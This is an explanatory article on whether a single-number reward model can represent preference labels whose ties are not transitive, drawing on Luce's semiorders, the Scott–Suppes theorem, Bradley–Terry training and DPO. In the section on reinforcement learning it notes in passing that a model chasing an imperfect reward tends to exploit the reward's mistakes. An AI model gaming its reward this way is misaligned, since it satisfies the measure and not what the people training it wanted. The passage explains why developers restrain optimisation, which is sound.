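# Can a Scalar Reward Model Represent Preference Labels with Just-Noticeable-Difference Ties?

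## Preference labels, ties and the single reward number

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers train it on preference labels, which are the verdicts of judges who compare two responses to the same prompt. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that turned text-predicting language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

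Two responses may differ by so little that a judge calls them tied. Such ties need not be transitive. A judge can see no difference between a and b, or between b and c, and still clearly prefer a to c. Equality between numbers is transitive, so it is not obvious that a scalar reward model, which gives each response a single number, can represent these labels. Duncan Luce's 1956 theory of semiorders settles much of this question.

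### From a comparison to a reward

To produce a preference label, a judge reads two responses to the same prompt, written by one or more language models, and records which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take their running example from PRISM, a public dataset of such feedback. In it, someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the judge preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only which response the judge preferred. The notation x ≻ y stands for a strict label, meaning that the judge preferred x to y, and x ~ y stands for a tie, meaning that the judge found neither response noticeably better.

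*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists paid annotators, domain experts, other AI models and automatic checkers as sources of labels. Developers ask for comparisons rather than example answers to imitate, largely because comparing is easier. Liu and colleagues note that most people can choose between two drafts more easily than they can write the ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy.

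The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small addition. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard design: a single linear layer takes the network's internal state at the last token of the response and turns it into one number. To fit that number to the labels, developers need an assumption about how judges choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each response a positive strength and sets the chance that x beats y at x's share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of x is e^r(x), where r(x) is the reward, the formula becomes

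In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers response x to response y is P(x ≻ y) = e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + e^(r(y))) = σ(d), where r is the scalar reward, d = r(x) − r(y), and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The quantity d is the reward gap. The model gives x a 50% chance of winning at a gap of 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2, and about 95% at 3. The chances that x wins and that y wins always add up to 100%, so the model leaves no probability for a tie.

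Training follows from the formula. For each label in which the judge preferred x, the loss is

−log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.13 when x's reward is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. Minimising the average loss over all labels is logistic regression on reward differences, and it finds the rewards that make the observed labels most probable.

Only differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt affect the predicted probabilities and the loss. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing on its own. The labels also don't determine how a response to one prompt compares with a response to another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with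 code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program. A network may still produce rewards for both, and they may look sensible, but the labels did not put them on one scale. The formulas leave out the prompt because every comparison here is between responses to the same prompt.

### What developers do with the reward

The simplest use is to generate several responses, score them all and keep the one with the highest reward. This needs only the order of the rewards. Reinforcement learning also uses their sizes. It adjusts the language model so that high-reward responses become more likely, while a penalty holds the model close to its starting point, because a model that chases an imperfect reward without restraint tends to exploit the reward's mistakes. Write π(x) for the probability that the adjusted model gives response x, and π_ref(x) for the probability under the model before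 this stage. The aim is to maximise

average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. β sets the penalty's weight.

This problem has an exact solution, and the argument is short. Define a new distribution ρ(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Some rearranging turns the quantity to maximise into β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ ρ). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals ρ. The best model is therefore

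π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

For any two responses, the new ratio of their probabilities is the old ratio multiplied by exp(d/β). With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 makes x about 2.7 times as likely relative to y as it was before, and a gap of 0.5 makes it about 148 times as likely. A gap of zero leaves the ratio unchanged. Training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows that the reward gap between two tied responses matters, because the optimised model may heavily favour one of them even though the judge saw no difference.

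Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x) = β · log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) plus a constant. It then substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels, so the language model learns directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model. As Liu and colleagues point out, the method still assumes that one number per response underlies the preferences.

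### Where ties enter

Ties appear in the data only if the form lets judges record them. Many forms include a middle option. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a five-point scale for human evaluation on which either completion can be much better or slightly better, or the two can tie. Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, also allows ties, as does a widely used prompt for AI judges that Lambert reproduces. Other forms have no middle option. For example, Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, and with an even number of points the judge has to lean one way.

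Judges often declare ties when they are allowed to. MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 response pairs, each with four annotations, two by people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two by crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues removed the pairs in which either text was very long, which left 9,846, and found that 26.32% of the remaining annotations were ties.

A more recent dataset, from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), has a smaller share of ties. Its 87 participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. For each participant, an AI model had picked the 15 pairs out of 100 in which that access made the largest difference, which should have made ties less common. Participants still marked 148 of 821 pairs (18%) as "about the same". The share also varied with the model that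 wrote the answers, from 9.8% for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 21.1% for GPT-5.2 under the same instructions, so a tie rate depends on the pairs as well as the judges.

Ten participants in the same study came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one answer much better, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a very small sample, but this is what one would expect if the slight differences were close to the smallest difference in quality that a judge reliably detects, which perception researchers call the just-noticeable difference (JND).

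Some ties come from ratings or rankings rather than direct comparisons, which affects whether they are transitive. For part of its training data, Cohere asked annotators to rate each completion separately and treated equal ratings as a tie. These ties are transitive as long as each response keeps a single rating. If a and b both got a 4, and b and c both got a 4, then a and c also tie. Ties in a ranking are transitive too, because tied responses share a rank. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Intransitive ties can appear only when judges compare pairs one at a time and a prompt has at least three responses.

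The Bradley–Terry loss expects a winner, so developers have to do something with a tie before training. There are three usual treatments.

- **Drop it.** Kaufmann and colleagues ignored tied annotations in both training and testing. The team behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* went further and discarded slight preferences as well, which left 291 clear ones.
- **Count it as half a win for each side.** Cohere does this when it computes win rates between models. In the second stage of training its reward model, it also gives reliably tied pairs a target probability of 0.5.
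- **Force a choice.** For *PAWS* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from preferences, ten people compared pairs of videos of a simulated robot and had to pick one each time. The form had no tie button.

The same pipeline can use more than one of these treatments. Cohere trains its reward model partly on rated pairs with the ties excluded and partly on tied pairs with the 0.5 target.

### Three responses and one number

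Suppose a judge compares three explanations of how vaccines work. Response b lacks one small clarification that a has, and c lacks a further one. Side by side, a and b look equally good, and so do b and c. But c lacks both clarifications that a has, and the judge notices. The labels are

a ~ b, b ~ c, a ≻ c.

A careful judge who notices only differences greater than 1 would give these labels if the true qualities were 1.2, 0.6 and 0.

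The natural reading of a tie is that the two responses should have equal rewards. Then r(a) = r(b) and r(b) = r(c), so r(a) = r(c), but the strict label requires r(a) > r(c). No rewards satisfy all three conditions, so a larger network or more data would not help. A scalar reward model therefore cannot represent these labels exactly, where an exact representation gives equal rewards to ties and correctly ordered rewards to strict labels.

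That strict reading is arguably wrong, since the judge claimed only that the difference between a and b was too small to notice, not that they were equally good. In a threshold representation, a tie means that the two rewards differ by no more than some fixed threshold, and a strict label means that the preferred item's reward is higher by more than that threshold. With a threshold of 1, rewards of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 for a, b and c reproduce all three labels. An order-only representation is weaker still. The rewards must put strictly labelled pairs in the right order, but ties place no constraint on them. Here that requires only r(a) > r(c), and b could have a reward of 50 or of −50.

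So the same three labels have no scalar representation in the first sense and many in the other two. One reward and one threshold can reproduce some larger sets of labels but not others, depending on the pattern of ties.

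## Semiorders: ties that need not be transitive

The best-known example of intransitive ties comes from *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956). Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. Cup 0 contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five cubes' worth. The drinker can't taste a hundredth of a cube, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next, but they prefer cup 0 to cup 400. If ties were transitive, the 400 ties between neighboring cups would imply that cup 0 and cup 400 tie as well.

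The puzzle is related to the sorites paradox, in which taking a single grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap. The economist Armstrong applied it to preferences before Luce did, in a similar example about bread and cheese, published in 1939, that Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021) mention in *Unit representation of semiorders I*. Luce added an exact description of the relation that such judgements form, which he called a semiorder.

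Suzuki (2010) points out in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* that the just-noticeable difference of perception research is a statistical concept, since people notice a difference of a given size on some trials and miss it on others. Luce wanted a non-statistical counterpart, so the idealised drinker either can tell two cups apart or cannot, and gives the same answer every time.

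### Weak orders and semiorders

When a judge compares every pair in a finite set of items, either one item in a pair beats the other (x ≻ y) or neither does (x ~ y). If both ≻ and ~ are transitive, the labels form a weak order. In exam results, for example, students with equal marks tie, and the marks divide the class into ranked groups.

A utility function u gives each item a number for how good the judge finds it, which is also what a reward is meant to be. By a theorem of Georg Cantor's, which Suzuki restates, labels form a weak order exactly when some utility function satisfies

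x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y).

Tied items then have equal utilities, so labels can be represented exactly if and only if they form a weak order, which the coffee labels do not.

Labels on a finite set form a semiorder when they have a threshold representation, that is, when some utility function u and one positive number δ satisfy

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Suppose the coffee drinker can taste any difference of more than half a cube. We can then assign cup i the utility −i/50 and set δ to 1. Cups up to 50 places apart tie, and the drinker prefers the less sweet of any two cups farther apart. Every weak order is also a semiorder, because we can always space the utilities of its groups more than δ apart.

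To use this definition directly, one has to find the numbers. The logician Dana Scott and the philosopher Patrick Suppes gave an equivalent definition that mentions only the labels. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified Luce's original axioms to three, which must hold for all items w, x, y and z:

- It is never the case that x ≻ x.
- If x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w or z ≻ y.
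- If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ w or w ≻ z.

Different letters in the axioms may stand for the same item, so the axioms imply that strict labels are transitive. If x ≻ y and y ≻ w, the axiom about two strict labels and four letters (with y in place of z) gives x ≻ w or y ≻ y. Nothing beats itself, so x ≻ w. Nor can x and y beat each other, since transitivity would then give x ≻ x.

### What a single threshold rules out

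Once strict labels are transitive, each of the two longer axioms forbids one arrangement of four items.

In the **two-pairs pattern (2+2)**, a ≻ b and c ≻ d, and every comparison between the two pairs is a tie. No utility with one threshold can produce this, because whichever winner has the higher utility would also beat the other pair's loser:

If u(a) ≥ u(c), then u(a) ≥ u(c) > u(d) + δ, so a ≻ d, which contradicts a ~ d. If u(c) > u(a), then u(c) > u(a) > u(b) + δ, so c ≻ b, which contradicts b ~ c.

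In the **chain-and-outsider pattern (3+1)**, a ≻ b ≻ c (and so a ≻ c), while a fourth item d ties with all three. Here the chain is too long for d to be close to both of its ends:

Suppose a scalar reward u and a fixed threshold δ represent the labels, so that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ, and x ~ y when neither is preferred. If a ≻ b ≻ c, then u(a) > u(b) + δ > u(c) + 2δ. But if a ~ d and d ~ c, then u(a) ≤ u(d) + δ ≤ u(c) + 2δ, which contradicts the first inequality, so no choice of u and δ can represent all four labels.

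With a threshold of 1, for example, c might have utility 0 while a has utility 2.2. An item that ties with c has utility at most 1, and one that ties with a has utility at least 1.2.

Smaller sets of labels can also fail. Three items make three pairs, and each pair has three possible labels, so there are 27 ways to label them. If we ignore the names of the items, there are only seven different patterns.

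| Pattern | Number of labellings | Weak order? | Semiorder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ~ b, b ~ c, a ~ c | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| a ≻ b, a ≻ c, b ~ c | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| a ≻ c, b ≻ c, a ~ b | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a ≻ c | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| a ~ b, b ~ c, a ≻ c | 6 | No | Yes |
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a ~ c | 6 | No | No |
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a | 2 | No | No |

So a threshold allows only one new pattern on three items, the one from the coffee example. Two differences that are each too small for the judge to notice can add up to one that the judge notices.

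Strict preferences, unlike ties, must be transitive. If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, each gap is larger than δ, so the gap between a and c is larger than 2δ and the judge should notice it easily. Limited discrimination doesn't explain why a judge would call a and c tied. A strict cycle is a more serious violation, since it would require u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a). It therefore matters whether labels described as "intransitive" are ties or strict preferences, because a threshold predicts intransitivity only in ties.

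With four items there are 729 ways to label the six pairs. In 219 of them, every group of three items passes the test in the table. Of these, 183 are semiorders. The other 36 are the different ways to assign the four items to the two-pairs pattern (12 ways) and the chain-and-outsider pattern (24 ways).

Scott and Suppes note that one can test for a semiorder by checking the items four at a time, because no axiom involves more than four. A prompt with nine responses, for instance, has 126 groups of four to check.

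### The Scott–Suppes theorem and the hidden order

The short proofs above show that labels from one utility and one threshold always avoid the forbidden patterns. Scott and Suppes proved the converse, which is much less obvious. For a finite set of items and any positive number δ, their theorem is:

The relation ≻ satisfies the three axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

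The size of δ doesn't matter, since multiplying every utility by 5 turns a solution with a threshold of 1 into one with a threshold of 5. It also doesn't matter whether a gap of exactly δ counts as noticeable, because Bouyssou and Pirlot note that the utilities for a finite set can always be chosen so that no gap equals δ. They also list twelve later publications with alternative proofs of the theorem. For infinite sets, the theorem needs an additional condition.

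For reward models, the theorem means that if a judge has compared every pair of responses to a prompt and the labels satisfy the axioms, then we can assign each response one reward so that the rewards and a single threshold reproduce every label. The theorem also gives a recipe for finding these rewards, which first ranks the responses, including those that tie, and then assigns rewards from the lowest rank up.

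How can anyone rank two items that the judge couldn't tell apart? The answer is to look at how each compares with third items. There are two kinds of evidence that a belongs above b:

- a beats some item that b does not beat.
- Some item beats b but does not beat a.

The vaccine explanations from the introduction, with a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c, contain both kinds. Response a beats c and b doesn't, so a belongs above b. Since a beats c but not b, b belongs above c. The hidden order is therefore a, b, c, although the judge called both neighbouring pairs tied.

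Scott and Suppes rank item x at least as high as y when everything that beats x also beats y, and x beats everything that y beats. Bouyssou and Pirlot call this relation the trace of the semiorder.

Every threshold representation must agree with this ranking. If a beats some item z and b does not, then u(a) > u(z) + δ ≥ u(b). If z beats b but not a, then u(b) + δ < u(z) ≤ u(a) + δ. Either way, u(a) > u(b). So two tied responses often can't have the same reward in a threshold representation, and the labels determine which response must have the higher reward.

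The method would fail if some evidence put a above b and other evidence put b above a. The axioms rule this out, and the cases show why only two patterns on four items are forbidden. Suppose a beats y but b doesn't, and b beats z but a doesn't. Then a ≻ y and b ≻ z are two strict pairs with only ties between them, which is the two-pairs pattern. The same pattern appears if some item beats a but not b and another beats b but not a.

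The two kinds of evidence could also conflict. Suppose a beats y but b doesn't, and some item z beats a but not b. Then z ≻ a ≻ y is a chain and b is tied with every item in it, which is the chain-and-outsider pattern. Semiorders exclude this pattern, so all the evidence about a pair supports the same ordering.

If a and b compare identically with every item in the set, there is no evidence for ranking one above the other, and they share a place in the hidden order. Scott and Suppes call such items perfect substitutes and merge them before assigning numbers, so they get the same utility. This always happens when a and b are the only two responses and the judge calls them tied. Adding a third response may separate them. As long as the labels still form a semiorder, further responses can refine the hidden order in this way but can't reverse it, because the earlier evidence remains and any evidence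 contradicting it would violate the axioms.

The hidden order of a semiorder can be found by scoring each item and sorting by score. An item's score is the number of items it beats minus the number that beat it. This works because a higher item beats everything that a lower one beats and loses only to items that also beat the lower one.

### Assigning the numbers

Suppose five items a, b, c, d and e have utilities 3.0, 2.4, 1.7, 0.9 and 0, and that the threshold is 1. Neighbouring utilities differ by 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so each item ties with its neighbours. Items two places apart differ by at least 1.3, so the judge notices. Of the ten labels, four are ties and six are strict:

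a ~ b, b ~ c, c ~ d, d ~ e
a ≻ c, a ≻ d, a ≻ e, b ≻ d, b ≻ e, c ≻ e

The labels alone are enough to recover the hidden order. Item a beats three items and loses to none, so its score is 3. The scores of b, c, d and e are 2, 0, −2 and −3. Sorting by score gives the order a, b, c, d, e, with no two items sharing a score.

Scott and Suppes number the items from the bottom, so here e is item 0, d is item 1, and so on up to a, item 4. They set the threshold to 1 and give item 0 the utility 0. Any item i that ties with item 0 gets the utility i/(i + 1). These utilities (1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on) rise with i but never reach 1, so all of these items stay within the threshold of item 0.

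An item that beats item 0 needs a different rule. Let j be the lowest-ranked item that ties with item i. Since i beats j − 1, its utility must be more than 1 above that of j − 1. Since i ties with j, its utility must be no more than 1 above that of j. These two limits mark out a slot, and Scott and Suppes place the item a fraction i/(i + 1) of the way up it:

u(i) = u(j−1) + 1 + (i/(i+1)) · (u(j) − u(j−1)).

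If i beats every item below it, the slot has no upper limit, and they use u(i−1) + i + 1 instead.

For the five items, the steps are as follows.

1. Item e gets 0.
2. Item d ties with e, so it gets 1/2.
3. Item c beats e and ties with d. Its slot runs from 0 + 1 to 0.5 + 1, and two thirds of the way up is 1.33.
4. Item b beats d and ties with c. Its slot runs from 1.5 to 2.33, and three quarters of the way up is 2.13.
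5. Item a beats c and ties with b. Its slot runs from 2.33 to 3.13, and four fifths of the way up is 2.97.

The resulting gaps, from the top down, are 0.84, 0.79, 0.83 and 0.5. All are below 1, and any two neighbouring gaps add up to more than 1, so the new numbers reproduce all ten labels.

To prove that this always works, we mainly need to check that each item gets a higher utility than the one ranked just below it. By the definition of the hidden order, item i beats everything that item i − 1 beats, so its slot is the same or higher. If the slot is the same, item i gets the higher utility because i/(i + 1) is larger than the fraction used for item i − 1. If the slot is higher, its lower limit is at or above the upper limit of item i − 1's slot, so item i again gets the higher utility.

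The positions then match the labels. Item i lies more than 1 above item j − 1, and so more than 1 above everything below that. It lies within 1 of item j, and so within 1 of everything ranked between them. In the hidden order, the items that i beats are the ones at the bottom, without gaps, so a single slot is enough.

### How little the labels fix

The construction did not recover the utilities that produced the labels, and no method could have. In the five-item example, write g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄ for the gaps between neighbours from the top down. The four ties require that each gap be at most 1. The strict labels between items two places apart require that

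g₁ + g₂ > 1, g₂ + g₃ > 1, and g₃ + g₄ > 1.

These conditions are also sufficient. They make every gap positive, and the three remaining strict labels follow. Gaps of 0.95, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.1 satisfy them too, so the ten labels fit all three of these sets of utilities:

| Item | Original utilities | Scott–Suppes construction | Alternating gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.0 | 2.97 | 2.1 |
| b | 2.4 | 2.13 | 1.15 |
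| c | 1.7 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| d | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sets differ even in which tied pairs are closest. In the original utilities, a and b are the closest neighbours and d and e are the farthest apart. In the Scott–Suppes numbers it is the other way round. With alternating gaps, a is nearly a full threshold above b, while b is barely above c. Swapping the gaps to 0.1, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.95 reverses this without changing any label.

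These differences would matter a great deal if developers used the numbers as rewards. With β at 0.1, as in the introduction, a gap of 0.95 between the tied responses a and b multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by more than 13,000, while a gap of 0.1 multiplies it by about 2.7. The same labels are compatible with either gap.

For weak orders, any increasing function of a valid utility is also valid, and *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) shows that every valid utility arises in this way. Semiorders allow less freedom. For instance, doubling the original five utilities while keeping the threshold at 1 would increase the gap between a and b from 0.6 to 1.2 and break their tie. Suppes and Zinnes write that the uniqueness problem for semiorders, which is to describe all the permissible changes, "appears to have no simple solution".

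The labels do determine the hidden order and some limits on the gaps. In every threshold representation, items a and e are more than 2 thresholds apart because a ≻ c ≻ e, and at most 4 apart because four ties connect them.

More items can make such limits much tighter. Suppose again that the coffee drinker notices differences of more than half a cube. The drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 51, cup 51 to cup 102, and so on for seven steps up to cup 357, so cups 0 and 400, the ends of the row, are more than 7 thresholds apart. Eight ties also connect them, from cup 0 to cup 50, cup 50 to cup 100, and so on, so they are at most 8 thresholds apart. Both limits hold for any utilities that fit the drinker's preferences and ties.

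Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) rely on this kind of information in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*. They argue that just-noticeable differences make utility functions "almost unique", so that comparing the sizes of utility differences makes sense. This is plausible for quantities such as sugar, which can be varied as finely as desired. Even then, the labels only loosely constrain the spacing within a single threshold. Preference data for reward models usually include only a few responses per prompt, so they are much closer to the five-item case.

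### Thresholds that vary with utility

A single fixed threshold looks like a strong assumption, because in many kinds of perception the smallest increase people notice grows with the quantity. People can feel the difference between one and two kilograms more easily than the difference between 30 and 31. A judge of AI responses might likewise notice a small improvement to a poor answer but miss an equally large improvement to an excellent one.

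Luce let the threshold vary with utility by using just-noticeable-difference functions, which give the smallest noticeable change at each level of utility. He showed that semiorders are essentially equivalent to a utility theory with such functions. Scott and Suppes later showed that a utility function with a constant threshold can represent any finite semiorder. So for finite sets, letting the threshold vary with utility produces no new relations, as long as utility plus threshold still rises with utility.

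Percentages give a simple case. Suppose the judge notices that x is better than y only when the quality of x is more than 10% higher. At quality 10 the threshold is 1, and at quality 50 it is 5. The rule is

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > 1.1 · u(y).

Taking logarithms turns this into

x ≻ y if and only if log u(x) > log u(y) + log 1.1.

On the logarithmic scale the threshold is the same everywhere, so the judge's labels form an ordinary semiorder.

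In the general case, let h(t) be t plus the threshold at utility t, so that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > h(u(y)). The same argument rules out the two-pairs pattern, because the winner with the higher utility still beats the other pair's loser.

The condition on h is needed to rule out the chain-and-outsider pattern. Suppose a ≻ b ≻ c and a ~ d. Then h(u(b)) < u(a) ≤ h(u(d)), and because h never falls as utility rises, u(d) is greater than u(b). Since u(b) is greater than h(u(c)), u(d) is too, so d ≻ c and d can't tie with all three. The labels satisfy the axioms, so the Scott–Suppes theorem gives new utilities that reproduce them with a constant threshold.

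We can picture each item as an interval that starts at its utility and ends at its utility plus its threshold. One item beats another when its interval lies wholly to the right, and two items tie when their intervals overlap. The intervals all have the same length if the threshold is constant. When the threshold varies, the lengths differ, but if utility plus threshold rises with utility, an interval that starts farther right also ends farther right, so none contains another. *Limits of interval orders and semiorders* (2011), a paper on very large orders of this kind, uses the same condition to show that such intervals form a semiorder.

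Bogart and West (1999), in *A Short Proof that "Proper = Unit"*, show how to make intervals equal in length when none contains another. They work from left to right, adjusting each interval to length 1 and moving the others to preserve every overlap and separation. This may be impossible if one interval contains another, as can happen when each item has its own threshold.

Suppes and Zinnes write that "unfortunately" one can prove a stronger result than Luce's, that a constant threshold always suffices. This is unfortunate because a varying threshold is more realistic, but the labels can't confirm it. Someone who fits rewards to the labels for one prompt can set the threshold to 1 without losing anything, but the fitted rewards won't show whether the judge was less sensitive to differences among good responses than among bad ones.

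## When a set of labels has a scalar representation

Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Whether one number per response can represent the labels then depends on what the numbers have to do with ties, and each of the three senses of representation has its own exact condition. (Noisy verdicts need a probability model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies the matching question there, which is when a Bradley–Terry reward can represent a distribution of comparisons.)

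### When the judge has compared every pair

By Cantor's theorem, a finite set of labels with no missing comparisons has an exact scalar representation if and only if the labels form a weak order. Preferences and ties must both be transitive because "greater than" and "equal to" are transitive for scalar scores.

For the other direction, let each response's reward be the number of responses it beats. If x ≻ y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so x gets the higher reward. If x ~ y, they beat the same responses and get equal rewards. Otherwise one of them, say x, would beat some z that y doesn't. Then either y ~ z, which together with x ~ y gives x ~ z, or z ≻ y, which together with x ≻ z gives x ≻ y. Both contradict the labels.

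By definition, labels have a threshold representation if and only if they form a semiorder. The Scott–Suppes theorem lets us test for this by checking groups of four items. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) state both this result and the one for weak orders in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*.

An order-only representation exists if and only if the strict labels contain no cycle. If there is a cycle, some response's reward would have to be greater than itself. If there is no cycle, we can set each response's reward to the number of steps in the longest chain of strict labels leading down from it. When x ≻ y, putting x on top of y's longest chain gives a chain with one more step, so x gets the higher reward.

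The table counts how many of the possible labellings meet each condition.

| Representation | Condition on the labels | 3 items (of 27) | 4 items (of 729) | 5 items (of 59,049) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Weak order | 13 | 75 | 541 |
| Threshold | Semiorder | 19 | 183 | 2,371 |
| Order-only | No strict cycle | 25 | 543 | 29,281 |

With five items, about half of all labellings have an order-only representation, 4% have a threshold representation and fewer than 1% have an exact one. These shares show how much weaker the order-only condition is, but they are not predictions about real data, because judges don't label at random.

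The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward. If developers remove ties first, a perfect score shows only that the rewards are an order-only representation. For the labels a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ~ c, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 score 100%, although no utility and threshold fit all three labels. Accuracy would also stay the same if the model put two tied responses 100 points apart.

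If the form has no tie option, every label is strict and the three conditions coincide, because labels without a cycle then form a ranking with no ties. But forced choices can create cycles. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that labellers who have to choose between tied responses pick either one with equal probability. If three responses all tie, the three forced choices have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are strict cycles. So a quarter of the time the forced labels have no scalar representation of any kind, even though three equal rewards would have represented the original ties.

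### Missing comparisons

A judge may label only some of the pairs for a prompt. Unlike a tie, a missing comparison places no limit on the pair's reward gap. The labels have a scalar representation if some set of rewards fits all the labels that exist.

Economists have a similar problem because shoppers' purchases reveal only some of their preferences. Someone who buys x when y costs no more reveals that x is at least as good as y. If y costs less, the purchase reveals that x is better. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that some increasing utility function explains the purchases exactly when no cycle of these comparisons includes a strict one. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results that grew out of this theorem.

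The condition for an exact representation of incomplete labels has the same form. No cycle can include a strict label, where a tie counts as "at least as good" in both directions. To show that this is sufficient, we can group responses that are connected by ties, directly or through other responses. Under the condition, no strict label joins two members of the same group, and the strict labels between groups form no cycle. The longest-chain construction then gives each group its reward. For an order-only representation, the earlier condition and proof still apply because neither requires the judge to have compared every pair.

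For a threshold representation, we have to count ties. Set the threshold to 1 and walk from response to response along the labels, taking strict labels only from better to worse and ties in either direction. Each strict step lowers the utility by more than 1. Each tie raises or lowers it by at most 1. If the walk ends where it began, the total change is zero, so a closed walk with at least one strict step needs more ties than strict steps to make up the loss. This gives a test:

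A set of labels has no threshold representation exactly when some closed walk has at least one strict step and at least as many strict steps as ties.

The argument so far shows that such a walk rules out a threshold representation. The converse, that labels without such a walk always have one, follows from the algorithm described later in this section. The test reproduces the results for small patterns:

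| Labels | Closed walk | Strict steps | Ties | Threshold representation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee example | a ≻ c ~ b ~ a | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Chain with tied ends | a ≻ b ≻ c ~ a | 2 | 1 | No |
| Strict cycle | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a | 3 | 0 | No |
| Two-pairs pattern (2+2) | a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d ~ a | 2 | 2 | No |
| Chain-and-outsider pattern (3+1) | a ≻ b ≻ c ~ d ~ a | 2 | 2 | No |

A closed walk with a strict step rules out an exact representation, however many ties the walk has. It also rules out a threshold representation if the ties don't outnumber the strict steps, and an order-only representation if the walk has no ties. Dropping ties from a dataset therefore removes every obstacle except strict cycles.

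Dziewulski (2016), in *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference*, developed a cycle test for shoppers who notice only large enough differences, and applied it to the grocery purchases of 494 households. The purchases of 396 households contained cycles that Afriat's theorem forbids. For those households, the median threshold needed to explain the purchases was about 7%, meaning that the shopper would notice a bundle 7% larger. A large enough threshold can explain any set of purchases, but not any set of preference labels, because a strict label records that the judge noticed a difference. With these labels, raising the threshold only rescales the utilities.

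### An example with six responses

Suppose a judge labels six of the 15 pairs among six responses:

a ≻ b, b ~ c, c ≻ d, d ~ e, e ≻ f, f ~ a

The labels form a closed walk with three strict steps and three ties, so they fail the test. Written out, the conditions are

u(a) > u(b) + 1 ≥ u(c) > u(d) + 1 ≥ u(e) > u(f) + 1 ≥ u(a),

which would make u(a) greater than itself.

Any five of the six responses have a threshold representation, so no four of them show a forbidden pattern. For instance, without f, the utilities a = 1.2, b = 0, c = 0.9, d = −0.3 and e = 0 fit all the remaining labels. Longer rings that alternate between strict labels and ties behave the same way, so when comparisons are missing, checking every group of a fixed size cannot guarantee that the whole set has a threshold representation.

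This doesn't contradict the Scott–Suppes theorem, which assumes that the judge has compared every pair. Comparing a with d would bring the problem down to four responses, whatever the result. If the judge preferred a, then a ≻ d ~ e ≻ f ~ a would be a closed walk with two strict steps and two ties. If the judge called them tied, a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d ~ a would be another. If the judge preferred d, a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d ≻ a would be a closed walk with three strict steps and one tie. Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk (2017), in *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders with Interval Lengths*, use shortcuts like this to prove a more general theorem. They show that in a fully compared set whose strict labels are transitive, the shortest offending walk must contain one of the two forbidden patterns, since otherwise a shortcut would make it shorter.

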